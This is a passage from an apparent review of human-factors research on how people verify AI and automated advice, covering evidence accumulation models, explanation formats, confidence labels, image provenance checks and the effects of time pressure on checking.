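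The stakes may not have felt different to the two groups, either. Both gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of five out of five. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole task, so a single error didn't reduce it by a fixed amount, and participants who had already fallen well below 75% or 90% had little to lose from further errors. A better test would charge participants a known amount for each error and each second, and record which parts of the image they inspected before answering.

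## How does checking lengthen a response?

Johnson's raised-stakes group took longer to decide but was no more accurate, and decision times alone can't show why. The participants may have wanted more evidence before they answered, or they may have found the evidence harder to read. Psychologists use evidence accumulation models to distinguish between these explanations. They developed the first such models in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for quick choices between two options, and have since applied them to people who receive advice from a machine.

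### The parts of a response time

In an evidence accumulation model, a person choosing between two answers gathers evidence for each until one total reaches a threshold, then gives that answer. The response time depends on where the totals start, how fast they grow and how high the threshold is. It also includes a fixed "non-decision time" for seeing the problem and pressing the key.

Suppose the drone operator has to say whether a box marks a launcher or a truck, and the box marks a truck. Evidence for "truck" starts at 0 and grows by 50 units a second, the decision threshold is 100 units, and perception and movement together take 0.3 seconds. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

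| What changes | Calculation | Time to answer "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 ÷ 50 + 0.3 | 2.3 seconds |
| The threshold rises to 120 | 120 ÷ 50 + 0.3 | 2.7 seconds |
| The rate falls to 40 | 100 ÷ 40 + 0.3 | 2.8 seconds |
| The operator first waits 5 seconds for a timestamp | 5 + 100 ÷ 50 + 0.3 | 7.3 seconds |

The higher threshold and the slower rate cause similar delays, but they have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose the operator was expecting a launcher, so evidence for "launcher" starts at 45 and grows by 30 units a second. It reaches the threshold of 100 after 1.83 seconds, before the evidence for "truck" does at 2 seconds, so the operator answers wrongly. With the threshold at 120, "truck" reaches it first, after 2.4 seconds rather than 2.5 for "launcher", and the operator answers correctly. A slower rate for "truck" would make the wrong answer even more likely.

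In real decisions, the starting points and rates vary from case to case, so researchers look for the values that best reproduce both the spread of a person's response times and the share of errors. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) describes how each change affects the data. Raising the threshold or lowering the rate makes responses slower and more variable, but a higher threshold increases accuracy while a lower rate reduces it. Lengthening the non-decision time delays every response by the same amount and doesn't affect accuracy. If waiting for a timestamp always took five seconds, the wait would look like longer non-decision time, although the timestamp might then change what the operator believes.

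### Extra caution with AI advice

People might be slower with an AI's advice because they demand more evidence before acting on it, or because they get less information from it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. They showed 46 people recruited online 196 X-rays of limbs, half of them with a fracture. Above each image was advice such as "AI: Fractured" or "Other participants: Fractured", and people pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. Everyone saw all the images twice, once with each supposed source. The researchers set the advice to be right about 65% of the time, and people who took too long saw a message to hurry.

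People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice carried the AI label. They accepted 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice, and the label made no detectable difference to either figure. Wrong advice slowed people by 125 milliseconds, slightly more than the label did.

The researchers compared eight versions of an evidence accumulation model. In the best-fitting version, the threshold differed between AI and human advice but the rate did not. To agree with correct advice from the AI, people needed 3.90 units of evidence, compared with 3.51 for correct advice from other participants. Evidence grew by about 4 units a second, so the extra 0.39 units would take roughly a tenth of a second, close to the measured delay. The probability that the AI threshold was higher was 99% for this response and between 82% and 94% for the other three (disagreeing with correct advice,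 and agreeing or disagreeing with wrong advice).

These threshold estimates may include something that happened during the decision. In the best-fitting version, the threshold also depended on whether the advice was right. With human advice, for instance, people needed 3.51 units to agree when it was correct but 2.58 when it was wrong. Boag and colleagues point out that a threshold has to be set before the person sees the problem, but people couldn't know whether the advice was right until they looked at the X-ray. The comparison between AI and human advice is more reliable, because the source stayed the same for a whole block of images and people could decide in advance how careful to be.

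In a second experiment with 46 people, van Maanen and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from trained radiologists. They expected this to widen the gap between human and AI advice, but people took only 47 milliseconds longer with AI advice. Agreement differed this time, but only for correct advice on images without a fracture, where people accepted 92% of the radiologists' advice and 88% of the AI's. The evidence for higher thresholds with AI advice was weaker than before. The probability that the AI threshold was higher ranged from 70% to 83% for three of the four kinds of response and was 31% for the fourth. The researchers treat this as a replication, which is fair for the response times but overstates the evidence for the thresholds.

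Over 196 X-rays, a 90-millisecond delay adds up to about 18 seconds. The participants couldn't open other material or consult anyone, so the delay reflects hesitation rather than time spent on a separate check. They were not clinicians, and the researchers didn't ask whether they believed the labels.

People don't seem to be warier of AI on every kind of question. *A race to belief* (2025) applied a similar model to people's choices between an AI and a human as a source of information in 30 situations. Evidence built up towards the AI for questions about knowledge and towards the human for social questions. Reading an X-ray is arguably a question about knowledge, so people may prefer the AI as a source and still be somewhat cautious about its individual answers.

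### Advisor or trigger?

Van Maanen and colleagues compared two sources of advice, so their results don't show how deciding with advice differs from deciding alone. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues made that comparison in 2021 in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, using a simulated air traffic control task. Two aircraft at the same altitude flew towards a crossing point, and participants had up to eight seconds to say whether the aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. The 24 participants, who were students and volunteers rather than controllers, each made 2,400 decisions over two days. For half of these, the word "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" appeared beside the aircraft, and this advice was right 90% of the time. Wrongly accepting the advice reduced a participant's bonus nine times as much as wrongly rejecting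 it.

The researchers tested two ways in which advice could affect a decision. It could speed up the buildup of evidence for the recommended answer, which they call excitation, or slow it down for the other answer, which they call inhibition. Excitation can trigger a response by itself if it is strong enough, whereas with inhibition the aid can only advise, because a person still needs evidence from the screen to reach either threshold.

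Suppose two aircraft are in conflict. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" grows by 50 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 30, and the person gives whichever answer reaches 100 first. If the aid correctly says "conflict" and acts only by inhibition, the rate for "no conflict" might fall to 20. The right answer still takes 2 seconds, but the wrong one is less likely to beat it. If the aid wrongly says "no conflict", the rate for "conflict" might fall to 40, and the right answer would take 2.5 seconds. With strong excitation, the same wrong advice might raise the rate for "no conflict" from 30 to 70, and the person would give the wrong answer after 1.43 seconds.

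The results looked much more like inhibition:

| Advice | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy without it | Time for correct answers with the aid | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate and slowed their correct answers by almost half a second. In the fitted model, the inhibition effects were about 10 to 13 times as large as their statistical uncertainty, while the excitation effects were only two to three times as large as theirs. Thresholds barely changed. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, people were about 92% accurate overall, slightly better than either the aid or the person alone.

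People looked at the aircraft on every trial, and they took longer to reach the right answer when the advice was wrong. In this model, that delay explains the extra half second, not a decision to verify the advice. A slow response to a recommendation is therefore not necessarily a sign of distrust.

In a follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), Strickland, Loft and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. The more reliable aid had larger effects on people's choices and response times, and people trusted it more. The fitted model suggests that people treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, but accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's advice, as if it partly triggered their responses. People who did this more also reported more trust, whereas the 2021 experiment found no significant link between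 trust and the aid's effects on accuracy or speed.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern that fits both results. People mostly use inhibition when an aid is no better at the task than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. The participants in 2021 were about as accurate as their aid, and they had a strong financial reason not to follow it blindly. An aid that triggers a response can save time, which is sensible if its advice is rarely worth checking. But people then also follow its wrong advice quickly, without the half second of hesitation that might have alerted them or an observer.

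In direct accumulation, the aid supplies some of the evidence for a response, and people can still get the rest by looking at the aircraft on the screen. In the 2023 experiment, people sometimes answered correctly despite wrong advice, and these answers were slower than their unaided answers to matching problems.

### Choosing how much evidence to gather

In the X-ray and air traffic tasks, all the evidence was on the screen from the start. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which people had to produce the evidence themselves and decide when they had enough. This is closer to what an operator does when asking for more information.

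Each of the 126 participants steered a ship on a screen with six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. The only way to find it was to move and see which ship responded. About a quarter of the ships' moves were random, so a single move proved little. Participants could take between 5 and 35 steps, at least a second apart, before naming the ship and its behaviour. They did eight trials alone, then 16 with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth step onwards, then two more alone. (Half of them also saw the aid's reason for its choice, which made no significant difference to the number of steps.)

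People were more accurate with the aid and took fewer steps, an average of 15.85 compared with 20.01 without it. This saved at least four seconds per trial. If people had only lowered their threshold for evidence, we would expect them to become less accurate, so the aid probably made each step more informative, for instance by showing people which ship to watch. Patton and colleagues use the number of steps as an indicator of when people felt they had enough evidence, but they didn't fit a model that could separate the threshold from the rate at which people gathered evidence.

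Some of the saving in steps may not come from the aid. When the researchers removed it for the last two trials, people used about 17 steps, well below their earlier unaided average. Practice or tiredness could explain this. But practice is unlikely to explain the better results with the aid, because people were less accurate in these last trials than in the first unaided ones.

People who took more steps were also more accurate. The correlation was 0.47 overall, 0.37 on trials with the aid and 0.33 on trials without it. On the aided trials, differences in the number of steps therefore account for about 14% of the differences in accuracy. More motivated people may have both moved more and thought harder, so the result doesn't show that any given person would have done better by taking more steps. On the aided trials, the aid also used the same movements as evidence, and in simulations its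 accuracy rose to about 94% after 24 steps. People who waited longer before answering therefore received better advice, and might have been more accurate even if they had simply followed it.

Gathering evidence didn't prevent over-reliance either. People can spend a lot of time collecting information without using it to test the advice. The aid was right 87% of the time, but people using it were right only 75% of the time. When it was wrong, they followed it on 71% of trials, a catch rate of 29%, after an average of almost 16 steps.

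### What a threshold leaves out

Standard evidence accumulation models assume that each response comes from one uninterrupted build-up of evidence, that the evidence arrives at a steady average rate, and that the threshold stays fixed until the person answers. Boag and colleagues note that some researchers would limit the models to tasks with average response times below 1.5 seconds, because slower decisions are more likely to have several stages. Others have found that the models work for more realistic decisions of up to about ten seconds. The air traffic task falls within this range.

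Asking for a document or a colleague's opinion breaks these assumptions. The person first decides to ask, then waits while little or no new evidence arrives, and then weighs information that wasn't available at the start. Suppose the operator's decisions usually take 2.3 seconds, but one in five includes a five-second wait for a timestamp. The average rises to 3.3 seconds although the operator is no more cautious than before. A researcher who had only the average and attributed the rise to caution alone would conclude that the threshold had risen from 100 to 150. This is one reason to look at the full set of times, which would show two separate clusters, one around 2 seconds and one around 7.

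The delays can also be much longer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people took an average of 28.9 seconds to decide when an AI recommended an answer. They took 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support, in which the AI helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers instead of recommending one. The difference of almost 20 seconds is more than 200 times the delay that van Maanen and colleagues found for the AI label. Accuracy was not significantly higher with hypothesis-driven support, but the kinds of error differed. Recommendations made people readier to answer "yes" than they were without AI, while hypothesis-driven support had no significant effect on this readiness. The study measured it with a decision criterion, which some papers also call a threshold. This criterion describes a leaning towards one answer, whereas the thresholds in the X-ray study describe how much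 evidence people want before giving either answer.

Researchers also need a lot of data to fit these models. Boag and colleagues recommend around 200 decisions per person in each condition, with errors on at least 5% of them. Johnson's participants judged only 40 images with the AI's help. A radiologist who asks a colleague for a second opinion twice a week would need almost two years to provide 200 examples, and would probably change how they worked in the meantime.

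Extended models can represent several stages, but recording when each stage begins and ends is often simpler for long checks. In the drone example, a threshold could describe at most part of the 25 seconds between the answer about the picture and the decision. Even during that part, the evidence didn't arrive at a steady rate, because the operator was looking up more of it.

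## How much time do explanations, sources and metadata add or save?

When the drone operator asked how old the picture was, the answer took two seconds. If the screen had shown the picture's age all along, the operator wouldn't have had to ask, but would have had one more number to read beside every box, including the boxes that raised no doubt. Extra information always takes some time to get and read, so it saves time overall only if it replaces a longer search.

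Whether to show information permanently or on request depends mainly on how often people need it. Suppose, as an invented example, that reading the picture's age takes half a second when it is always displayed and 2.5 seconds when the operator has to request it, including the wait. For 100 boxes, reading the permanent display takes 50 seconds. Requesting the age takes just as long if the operator needs it for 20 of those boxes, and longer if they need it for more. However, a busy operator may not read a permanent display at all. With information on request, people ask only when they already have a doubt, so an operator who sees nothing odd about a box won't find out that the picture is an hour old.

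### Explanations that are always on display

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports the largest time saving from a permanent display. In this experiment by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues, people had up to 60 seconds to choose uninhabited vehicles for missions, and could always see the automated aid's reasoning at one of two levels of detail. People with the more detailed display took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, a quarter less than the 18.0 seconds taken by people with the less detailed one.

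The task explains why. Each mission offered two vehicles, which differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, changed these figures, and the aid sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Suppose a vehicle needs 30 minutes, a storm adds 14, and the aid wrongly adds 10. The less detailed display showed a bar with the aid's final score, 40 minutes. To find the mistake, a person had to look up the original time and the storm's effect on the map, add them and compare the total with the bar. The more detailed display also showed the storm's symbol and the 10 minutes the aid had added, so the person only had to compare that 10 with the 14 on the map. If the aid had overlooked the storm, the symbol was missing.

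Participants also had to state on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate, which they couldn't do properly without checking, so much of the 4.5 seconds saved was probably checking time. People who are free to accept advice without looking at the reasons have less checking time to save. The format may also have mattered. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and bars, whereas most other studies used text, and they think this is why more transparency sped people up when some earlier work found the opposite.

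The more detailed display made good advice quicker to confirm. When the aid's advice was right, people with this display accepted it and correctly judged the information behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people with the less detailed display. But they were no better at catching errors, even though the display contained the numbers they needed to spot them. With the aid that was right 90% of the time, they rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for people with the less detailed display.

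*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found the same pattern with 131 students, a similar task and an aid that was right 75% of the time. The less detailed display had no bars. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds with the detailed display and 11.7 seconds without it. The detailed display also raised the share of correct advice that students accepted from 86% to 91%, but barely changed the share of wrong advice they rejected (73%, compared with 72%). That is about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, almost all from accepting good advice.

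The detailed display saved only one second here. These students had 25 seconds per mission, so they were already deciding quickly, and they didn't have to say whether the aid's information was accurate. Students with the plain display could skip the arithmetic and go with a rough impression, so the detailed display could save them less work.

An explanation can also be given before the task begins, so that reading it doesn't delay any decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship with advice from an imperfect collision-avoidance system. They told the students beforehand that the system considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules, which usually favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. When the system correctly advised turning left, against the usual rule, students followed the advice 61% of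 the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment where the system ignored the navigation rules.

The comparison is loose because both the system and the instructions had changed. It also concerns people's willingness to follow advice, not their speed, since everyone had a fixed eight seconds to respond and Pharmer and colleagues didn't report response times. But it suggests that telling people in advance what kind of correct advice will look wrong could avoid the need for an explanation during those eight seconds.

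### Explanations that doctors had to open

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 simulated lung cases each with help from a chatbot. The doctors read each case for up to 90 seconds, then saw the chatbot's diagnosis and used a button to open its explanation. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with the key evidence highlighted. The researchers also varied how often the chatbot was wrong. They measured the time from the start of the AI-assisted stage to the doctor's answer.

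| Format of the explanation | Time with the more reliable chatbot | Time with the less reliable chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 79.0 seconds | 107.0 seconds | 28.0 seconds |
| Table | 85.2 seconds | 91.1 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 87.3 seconds | 96.1 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Flowchart | 98.8 seconds | 112.6 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

The formats organised the same evidence differently, so layout alone made a difference of about 20 seconds per case with the more reliable chatbot. The decision tree was the fastest format with that chatbot and the second slowest with the less reliable one. A hospital that tested the formats only with a reliable chatbot would choose the tree, but if the chatbot later got worse, doctors there would take about 16 seconds longer per case than with the table.

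Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying the less reliable chatbot's advice. A tree leads the doctor branch by branch to one diagnosis, and is quick to follow when that diagnosis looks right. If it looks wrong, the doctor has to find the branch where the reasoning failed and work out where the other branch would have led. A table puts the findings side by side, so the doctor can compare them with a rival diagnosis almost as easily as with the chatbot's. This difference would explain the pattern, but the researchers didn't record which parts of the explanations the doctors read.

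We can't tell from this experiment whether the extra time was worthwhile. Doctors picked from three possible diagnoses and were right at least 95% of the time with every format, so accuracy had hardly any room to improve. Some explanations were slower to use than others, but every condition included one, so we also can't tell whether opening an explanation takes longer than managing without it. And because the researchers instructed the doctors to examine the explanations, we can't infer from their use of the button how often they would have wanted one.

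Doctors' preferences did not reliably indicate speed. Eight of the 22 preferred highlighted text, which received the highest trust ratings. Only three preferred the table, which had the shortest average time and the lowest trust rating. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) assesses performance, workload, trust, situational awareness and preference separately for each type of explanation, which avoids mistaking a popular explanation for an effective one.

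The benefit of an explanation depends on the difficulty of the case as well as the format. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help, and the more advanced explanations improved their performance most when the diagnosis was uncertain. A long explanation is most likely to be worth reading in such cases, because it takes just as long to read when the answer is obvious but helps little.

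### The whole document, a few passages or an AI's argument

Reading the source protects people from explanations that repeat the AI's mistakes, but it usually takes longer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by giving people three kinds of support for judging an AI's answers.

The 162 participants were split into three groups of 54, and each person judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another could open the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third group could open an explanation written by a language model but couldn't see the article.

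| Support | Time per correct judgment | Workload (0 to 20) | Correct judgments | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 11.6 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 9.7 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 9.5 | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published averages. If a is the share of judgments that were correct, p is the share of answers that people accepted, and exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the catch rate is (a − p + 0.3)/0.6. People with the AI explanation judged 80.8% of the answers correctly and accepted 86.5%, so their estimated catch rate is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 40%. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the others.

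The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. A manager who looked only at speed, workload and overall accuracy would therefore choose the AI explanation, and people using it would accept six out of ten wrong answers. People who read the three paragraphs took 7.6 seconds longer per answer. For every 100 answers, they caught about 12 more wrong ones and rejected about 10 more correct ones.

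Whether those 760 seconds are worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the extra time prevents only about two errors on net, at more than five minutes each. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad, as it might be for a lawyer who has to sign the result, the extra time prevents harm equal to about 50 wrongful rejections, or one for every 15 seconds.

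The paragraphs saved almost 13 seconds compared with the full article because people didn't have to search for the relevant evidence, though they still had to judge it themselves. The AI explanation replaced some of that judging too. Irons and colleagues compare this with older automation research, in which machines that gathered information usually helped, while machines that also recommended a decision made people worse at noticing errors.

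However, the AI explanations were biased towards defending the answer, because the researchers' prompt asked the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, but its explanations were often persuasive even when they were wrong. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they were often reading a defence of it. The 40% catch rate therefore applies to one-sided justifications, and an AI that set out the case for and against an answer might lead to a higher rate.

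For simple facts, such as the location of a study, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support, but for lists and summaries they were more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation. The evidence for a summary may be spread over a whole article, so a short extract or explanation can easily leave some of it out. Irons and colleagues treat this difference between answer types as exploratory.

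The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting evidence, so the times describe people who looked at it. They don't show how many people would open it in ordinary work, where answers given without it aren't discarded.

### Confidence scores and accuracy figures

Metadata can be as short as a single word, so reading it takes almost no time. It can save much more time if people use it to decide which advice they don't need to check. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the 131 students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told them, accurately, that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Correct decisions took 11.1 seconds with the labels and 11.3 without them, and accuracy was about the same.

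The students used the labels. They took 12.0 seconds over correct decisions and caught 74% of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident, compared with 10.3 seconds and 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice when the aid was highly confident. They became more suspicious on some missions and less suspicious on others, with no overall gain.

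The students could have saved far more time by accepting the "highly confident" advice immediately. At those rates, they got about 88% of those missions right after spending ten seconds on each, but would have got 90% right by following the advice. If they had done that and studied only the other half of the missions, their overall accuracy would have been about 86% instead of 85%, in roughly half the time. An accurate confidence label lets people check selectively, but they have to be willing to skip some checks. They might have good reasons not to, for instance if following the one in ten "highly confident" recommendations that is wrong could be a disaster.

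In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave half of 56 students a percentage score for the ship system's confidence in each recommendation. The scores had no detectable effect on how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the system. This isn't very surprising, because the scores varied much less than the system's accuracy. The system displayed scores of 65% to 69% on the hardest problems, where it was right about 59% of the time, and no more than 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A student who took the scores at face value had little reason to treat the two kinds of problem differently. Students in both groups followed the advice less often on harder problems, so they may already have noticed where the system tended to fail.

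An overall accuracy figure is even harder to apply to a single case. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine. A simulated recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, and was right on 83 out of 100 images with either one.

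| Setting | Images marked | Marks that were right | Images left unmarked | Unmarked images with no mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 45 | 39 (87%) | 55 | 44 (80%) |
| More false alarms | 57 | 45 (79%) | 43 | 38 (88%) |

An operator who knows only that the system is 83% accurate doesn't know how likely a particular mark is to be right, because that depends on the setting and on how common mines are. Suppose one image in 100 contains a mine. Out of 10,000 images, the system on the setting with fewer false alarms would mark 78 of the 100 with mines, but also 1,188 of the 9,900 without. Its overall accuracy would rise to about 88%, but only 6% of its marks would be right.

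Even that 6% is an average over clear and murky images. It can help an operator decide whether marks are generally worth checking, but judging a particular mark requires evidence about that mark, such as the shape of the shadow behind the object.

Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants the system's false-alarm rate before each set of images they worked through with its help. These participants trusted the system more than the others did, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same when the system's setting changed. The uninformed group became readier to report mines when the system raised more false alarms. Neither the setting nor the information affected response time. We would expect the information to have no effect on response time, because participants heard the rate once, before the first image of each set, and couldn't use it to rule any single image in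 or out.

Knocton and colleagues misstated the false alarm rate in their instructions. They told people that the system would raise false alarms on 12% or 24% of the trials, but those were its rates for images without a mine. False alarms occurred on only 6% or 12% of all trials, half as many as people had been told to expect. People who received these instructions still trusted the system more than those who were told nothing.

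### Signed records, watermarks and fabricated images

An aid can correctly identify a missile launcher in a fabricated picture. Explanations and confidence scores don't help detect the fabrication, because they concern what the aid did with the picture, not where the picture came from. An analyst who works with images from social media may need to verify their origin first.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, review tools for verifying images. One is a signed origin record, usually in a format called C2PA. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed statement of how it made or changed the file. Anyone can then check whether the signature is valid and whether the file has changed since. A valid record is good evidence about the file's history, but it doesn't show that the event in the picture happened. A signed photograph can show a staged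 scene, and a real picture of an old explosion can circulate with today's date in the caption.

A watermark is a pattern that an image generator hides in the pixels for a compatible detector to find. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, for example, adds both a watermark and a C2PA record to its images. If the detector finds the pattern, an AI tool probably made or edited the image. If it doesn't, the image may still come from a generator with a different watermark or none. People can also download some generators and run them on their own computers, where the provider can't control the result.

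A missing record proves even less. Wu and colleagues note that social media platforms can strip the record when they re-encode a picture, and that screenshots remove it too. Suppose one image in ten is fabricated, no fabricated image carries a valid camera record, and only 5% of genuine images still have theirs when they reach the analyst. An image without a record then has a 10.5% chance of being fabricated, up from 10% before the check. If 90% of genuine images kept their records, the chance would be about 53%. A missing record is therefore a useful warning for a news agency whose own cameras sign every picture, but it means almost nothing for a picture that has passed through several messaging apps.

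Analysts need evidence from outside the image. To check a payment screenshot, they have to look up the transaction in the bank's records, and to check a picture of a disaster, they have to confirm the location and find local sources. Some quicker checks have become less useful because generators that can search the web may put an accurate street sign into a picture of an event that never happened. Other generators can keep a person or object consistent across pictures, so images that seem to confirm each other may have the same maker.

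Fabricated images can cause delay even if they fool nobody. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to verify an image and receives ten genuine ones an hour, which is 50 minutes of work. If someone also sends four fabricated images an hour, the analyst receives 70 minutes of work every hour, and after six hours a new genuine image has to wait an hour to be checked. The sender spends little time or money, because image generators are fast and cheap. Verifying images faster or accepting some without a check would shorten the queue, but either could let fakes through.

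There is weak evidence that people who take longer are better at spotting fabricated material. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Interrupting the Chain*, August 2026) collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people on short news texts, some written by humans and others by older language models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Judgments that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about whether the news was true in 74.1% of cases, compared with 67.3% for quicker ones. Slower judgments about whether a human or a machine wrote the text were also more accurate than quicker ones, but were right only 56.4% of the time.

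Loth and colleagues call this result exploratory. They split the judgments at the median and didn't account for some people making several. Careful readers may have been both slower and more accurate. If so, making hasty readers wait would achieve nothing. Suspicion alone didn't seem to help much. People who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more inclined to think a machine had written a text, but were hardly any more accurate.

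The researchers also found that people got worse at detecting fake news as they went on, from 71.2% correct over their first ten judgments to 60.9% between the 21st and the 30th. A flood of fabrications would then both lengthen the queue and reduce the share of them that people caught. But participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so only a small minority can have reached the 21st, and the decline could reflect differences between them and the people who stopped earlier.

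### When does extra information shorten a decision?

Whether information speeds up or slows down a decision depends on what the person would have done without it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, three retrieved paragraphs saved almost 13 seconds for someone who would otherwise have consulted the full article. For someone who would have accepted the answer without checking, reading the paragraphs would add as much as 33 seconds.

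If everyone reads the paragraphs and accepting an answer without checking takes no time, the paragraphs shorten the average decision only if at least 72% of people would otherwise have consulted the article. For the AI explanation, the threshold is 55%. This is why extra information appears to save the most time in experiments that require checking, such as the vehicle-selection task, where people had to judge the aid's information on every mission. In an office where most people accept the AI's answers without checking, the same tool would probably slow them down because they would start checking.

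Information also slows a decision when it raises a doubt that it can't settle, because the person then has to look elsewhere. An hour-old timestamp or an explanation that doesn't fit the case can do this. The delay is worthwhile if the doubt helps the person catch an error often enough. Faster decisions should also be judged by how many errors people catch, since the AI explanation gave the shortest times in that experiment and by far the lowest catch rate.

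## What happens to checking when time is short?

The drone operator's full check takes 20 seconds. If the vehicle will be out of range in 15 seconds, the operator can check faster, check less, accept the label without checking, ignore the label and go by a first impression, or finish the full check and miss the deadline.

Response times can't show which of these happened, because the first four all produce a quicker decision. To tell them apart, researchers have to record what people looked at and how they responded to right and wrong advice, stop people when the time runs out, and count late answers separately from wrong ones. Most experiments do only one or two of these things.

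Whether a time limit creates pressure depends on how long the person needs. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes models that compare the time available with the time required. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes how researchers create pressure by telling people to hurry, giving everyone the same limit, or basing each person's limit on their untimed speed. A shared limit may put slow people under heavy pressure while fast people hardly notice it.

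### Searching a suitcase in five seconds

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking in an unusually direct way. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the software could record how much they searched and how fast. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Before half of the images, a simple aid gave a red or green signal. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

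People were right 90.4% of the time with a ten-second limit and 83.7% with a five-second limit. When a bag contained no weapon, the five-second group searched faster, uncovering about 13.8% of the screen per second compared with about 9.3% for the ten-second group. This didn't make up for the lost time, so they cleared bags after seeing less of them. When a bag did contain a weapon, they searched about as much of it as the ten-second group, but faster.

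The response times explain this difference. When people had ten seconds, they took about 6.5 seconds to correctly clear a bag and 3.1 seconds to spot a weapon. A five-second limit therefore usually gave them enough time to spot a weapon, but not to finish searching a bag without one.

Time pressure did not make people depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found greater dependence because their time limits were much stricter. They add that this task was fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so people had little reason to follow it. People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

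This last explanation fits the ten-second group better than the five-second group. Averaged over images with and without the aid, the ten-second group was more accurate than the aid, but the five-second group was slightly less accurate. The five-second group also found only about 85% of the weapons, while the aid flagged about 97%. If they had copied the aid, they would have been slightly more accurate overall and missed many fewer weapons. They may not have realised this, because they were told only that the aid could make both kinds of mistake.

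The missed weapons are harder to interpret because the researchers counted an answer as "no weapon" if someone ran out of time. The accuracy figures therefore don't distinguish an unfinished search from one that ended with the person clearing the bag. One participant in the five-second group never pressed the key for a clear bag and let the time run out instead.

A later study by Rieger and Manzey, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the same mouse technique with letters hidden in a simulated medical image, but this time the aid was highly reliable. Time pressure made people worse at detecting the letters when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. People searched less under pressure, and less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly.

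The aid alone still did better than the person and the aid together at every time limit. People's interventions therefore did more harm than good, as we would expect from the arithmetic for the 99% reliable aid. With an aid this good, a deadline that cuts checking short may do little harm.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

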